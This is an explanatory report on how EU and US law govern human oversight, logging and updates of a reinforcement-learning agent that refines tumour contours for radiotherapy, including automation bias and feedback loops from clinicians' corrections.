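Hospitals can look for over-reliance in their own records. *ESR Essentials* (2025), a guide from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, suggests tracking a segmentation model's Dice score and the time radiologists spend adjusting its masks. If the score rises and the time falls although the model hasn't changed, the radiologists may be accepting masks they should correct. This signal is ambiguous because people also edit less when they learn which edits matter, as the audit of routine contouring shows. A hospital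 could get a clearer answer by planting a few known errors among the results its clinicians review, as Court and colleagues did. Reviewing these cases would take staff time without helping any patient, and the hospital would have to make sure that no planted error reached treatment.

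## What regulators require of human oversight

Many of the safeguards against over-reliance are voluntary, but device and AI laws require some forms of oversight. Suppose a company sells an agent that refines a rough tumour contour over several steps before radiotherapy. An oncologist then edits and approves the result, and planning software uses it to calculate the dose.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already applies to this product. The AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, but for medical devices these duties start only in August 2028.

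### When the agent counts as high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the two conditions for products like this one. First, the AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act, or a safety component of such a product. Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside organisation checks that it meets the legal requirements. For medical devices, this organisation is a notified body.

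A non-binding FAQ from MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group of national device regulators, explains which device classes meet these conditions. Software in classes IIa, IIb and III is high-risk under this rule, but software in class I, the lowest, isn't because it normally needs no notified body. The Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so the contouring agent would be high-risk. According to Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, a single integrated procedure covers both laws.

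The answer is less obvious if the agent is one function of a larger planning program, because it would have to qualify as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act that July, excludes from that category AI used solely for automation or convenience that doesn't affect safety, but includes any component whose failure would endanger health.

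The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count incorrect outputs as failures. Software that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently can be a safety component because a fault could produce carbon monoxide, while software that only schedules the heating is not, because a fault would mean discomfort or a higher bill. The contouring agent is closer to the boiler software, since a wrong outline can direct radiation at healthy tissue. The doctors in the bladder study left about 70% of the original error in place, which weakens any argument from the company that an oncologist checks every contour.

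A hospital that builds its own agent could avoid the high-risk category. If it uses the agent only in-house and meets the conditions for such devices, it doesn't need a notified body, so the agent doesn't meet the second condition for being high-risk. The oversight duties could therefore apply to an agent that a company sells but not to the same agent made and used within a hospital. MDCG plans further guidance on in-house AI because of the possible risks.

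### The 2028 deadline

The AI Act's rules for high-risk medical devices were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. The amendment delayed them to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, the contouring company has no legal duty to meet the Act's oversight requirements.

If a company sells the first unit of a model before that date, it can keep selling identical units without complying until it significantly changes the design. MDCG had read the original Act more strictly and applied the deadline to each unit sold. The new rule gives companies a reason to keep an old design, even if a redesign would make the agent easier to oversee. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

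The duties could also become narrower. In December 2025, the Commission proposed taking medical devices largely out of the Act's direct scope. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, the Council and the European Parliament agreed in May 2026 not to do so. However, the amendment lets the Commission limit specific duties, including those on oversight, logs and transparency, where other product laws already give equal protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. A revision of the device rules is also pending, and the law firm Taylor Wessing expects it to be the main forum for deciding how the two sets of rules fit together.

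### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires the manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The manufacturer can build them into the software or specify them for the hospital to carry out. Article 14 lists five abilities that the overseer must have, "as appropriate and proportionate". The second column of the table lists ways the contouring company might provide for each.

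| What the overseer must be able to do | Possible measure for the contouring agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Test results for each tumour site and scanner type, with a warning when a scan is unlike the training data |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training on real cases in which the agent was wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | A label stating whether the contour includes a safety margin |
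| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Editing tools and a button that restores the starting contour |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A pause between rounds and a block on planning treatment with an unfinished contour |

The requirement on automation bias only concerns awareness, so it is weaker than it may seem. An oncologist can know about the bias and still be influenced by it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on manufacturers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The analysis also examines how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce.

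Article 14 mentions interpretation tools but doesn't require any particular one, so a company could arguably comply without explaining any of the agent's moves. Article 13, on transparency, requires that hospitals be able to interpret the output and use the system appropriately, with the help of clear instructions. MDCG reads the rules more broadly and writes that hospitals must be able to understand the "logic, limitations, and behaviour" of the AI in a device, but it doesn't name a method or a test of faithfulness. A company might therefore be able to present an attribution map as an interpretation tool without showing that the map reflects what caused the agent's moves.

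A stop button would be useless for an agent that finishes in under a second. For slower agents, the manufacturer has to work out when stopping is safe. MDCG notes that intervening in a critical part of highly autonomous surgery could put the patient at risk. Stopping an agent partway through a contour is harmless as long as nobody plans treatment with the unfinished contour. MDCG also calls for constraints that the system cannot override. A correction that locks part of the outline would be one such constraint.

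It is unclear whether a final approval click is enough. The click lets the oncologist reject a contour, but does little to help them detect an anomaly if they see only the finished contour and have a minute to check it. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and MDCG writes that manufacturers must validate human oversight as well as accuracy. But neither sets a minimum score, such as the share of planted errors that clinicians must catch. Article 14 doesn't require a second clinician either, because its rule on verification by two people covers only remote biometric identification. A manufacturer could make a stronger case that its oversight is effective by testing oncologists on contours with known errors.

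### Whether a stored trajectory is an adequate log

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. RGPD's *Article 12*, a copy of the legal text, lists three purposes for these logs:

- identifying risks and substantial modifications
- helping the manufacturer monitor the product after sale
- helping the hospital monitor the system's operation.

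The list doesn't mention an agent's individual actions, so it is unclear whether the company would have to store them. They would take up too little space to justify leaving them out. An agent that moves 128 points in five rounds, like the contour agents described earlier, produces six outlines per image including the starting one, or 1,536 coordinates in total.

A trajectory alone would still serve the three purposes poorly. Without the software version, an investigator can't tell whether an update caused a change in the agent's behaviour. The trajectory also ends when the agent stops, so it doesn't show what the oncologist edited, which slices they viewed or whether they dismissed a warning.

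*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events alone don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because they miss many serious failures that come from unclear roles, poor delegation or breakdowns in oversight. This is one reading of the law, and a company could answer that Article 12 covers only events relevant to its three purposes and doesn't mention recording everything a clinician does. But a hospital would struggle to monitor how the agent is used without any record of the clinician's edits.

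The Act also generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Radiotherapy can cause side effects years later, so a hospital that kept the log only for the minimum period would no longer have it to examine when they appeared. Rules on medical records may require the hospital to keep some of this information for longer.

### How the United States regulates the same agent

US device law has no direct equivalent of Article 14. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls the clinician's role mainly through a product's intended use, the manufacturer's statement of what the product is for. For example, triage software flags urgent scans so that a clinician reads them sooner. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2023) describes a letter in which the FDA reminded healthcare providers that such software cannot rule out a blocked artery in the brain.

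In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from the medical device rules, but not software that analyses medical images. Contouring software for radiotherapy is normally in class II, the middle of three risk classes. A company with a contouring agent would usually file a 510(k), an application to show that the agent is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. If the agent's intended use included review by an oncologist, the company would probably need a new application to sell it for use without review.

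The FDA's guidance on transparency is not binding. The principles it published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024 cover clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. Because they cover logic only when it is available, a company that can't explain why its reinforcement-learning agent moved a contour could still follow them by reporting how well the agent performs and where it tends to fail.

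Manufacturers normally need a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has allowed an exception called a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves certain changes in advance. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts. For the contouring agent, they might look like this:

- **Description of the changes:** the company will retrain the agent on scans from new scanner models.
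- **Protocol:** the company will test each new version on 200 scans outlined by three experts, release it only if it reaches a stated accuracy, and inform users of the update.
- **Impact assessment:** retraining could reduce accuracy on older scanners, so the test set will include them.

If the retrained agent passes, the company can release it without another application. Extending the agent to a new type of tumour would fall outside this plan.

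### Fixed policies and policies that keep learning

An agent that keeps learning from clinicians' corrections after approval comes to differ from the version the manufacturer tested, whereas one with a fixed policy does not. Neither EU nor US rules forbid such learning. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) explains that changes don't count as substantial if the manufacturer planned them and the original assessment covered them. The FDA's guidance on change control plans also covers updates that software makes automatically. Under both systems, the manufacturer has to specify in advance how the agent may change, which is difficult when the changes depend on clinicians' future corrections.

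Clinicians' corrections are also unreliable as ground truth. If oncologists removed only part of an error, as in the bladder study, an agent trained on their edited contours would reproduce the rest. After a few rounds, the remaining error might be too small to notice. The oncologists would then accept the contour, which would reinforce the error. They would also make fewer edits, so a company that judged quality by the amount of editing would think the problem was solved. The AI Act requires manufacturers of systems that keep learning to guard against such feedback loops. Comparing each version of the agent with contours that experts drew from scratch would reveal the error, but experts would need to draw new ones as scanners and guidelines changed.

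Frequent updates also create more opportunities for mistakes. Suppose one update in ten makes the agent worse, and testing catches 90% of these. Each update then has a 1% chance of putting a worse version into use. With weekly updates, the chance that this happens at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%.

If each hospital's agent learned separately, 50 hospitals would soon have 50 different policies, and an accident at one would be weaker evidence about the others. The company could avoid much of this by collecting corrections centrally and releasing one tested version to all hospitals once or twice a year. The policy would still learn from clinicians but would stay fixed between releases, which would make it easier to describe in a change control plan.

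In the EU, the company would also need a notified body with the right expertise. The EU's amendment lists separate codes for AI that processes images, AI that learns from its environment, and emerging technologies such as agentic AI. The contouring agent clearly processes images. It is less clear whether it needs the second code, because a fixed policy is learned by trial and error during training but does not change in the hospital.

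### What is known about authorised products

At least one authorised product seems to have used a reinforcement-learning agent. Siemens Healthineers has described a two-stage method for AI-Rad Companion Organs RT, its FDA-cleared contouring software. A deep reinforcement-learning network finds the region of the scan that contains the organ, then a one-pass network draws the contour. The agent's task is therefore more like the landmark and box searches described earlier than like refining an outline.

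No public document seems to describe an authorised product that uses an agent to refine a contour step by step. This is weak evidence that none exists, because public summaries of FDA decisions often include little detail about how a network was trained.

McNamara and colleagues examined 104 AI products for interpreting medical images that the FDA had cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Having no explanation was more common than any single type of explanation, largely because 59% of the products were for triage and did not mark findings on the image. Most of the products that offered an explanation showed a location, for example with a box or heatmap. Five described features in words, five gave measurements and one showed similar cases from its training data. None offered counterfactual images.

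These figures are three years old and don't cover contouring software. McNamara and colleagues also define an explanation generously, counting any mark that shows where a finding is. In detection software, that mark is the result itself and doesn't show why the network produced it.
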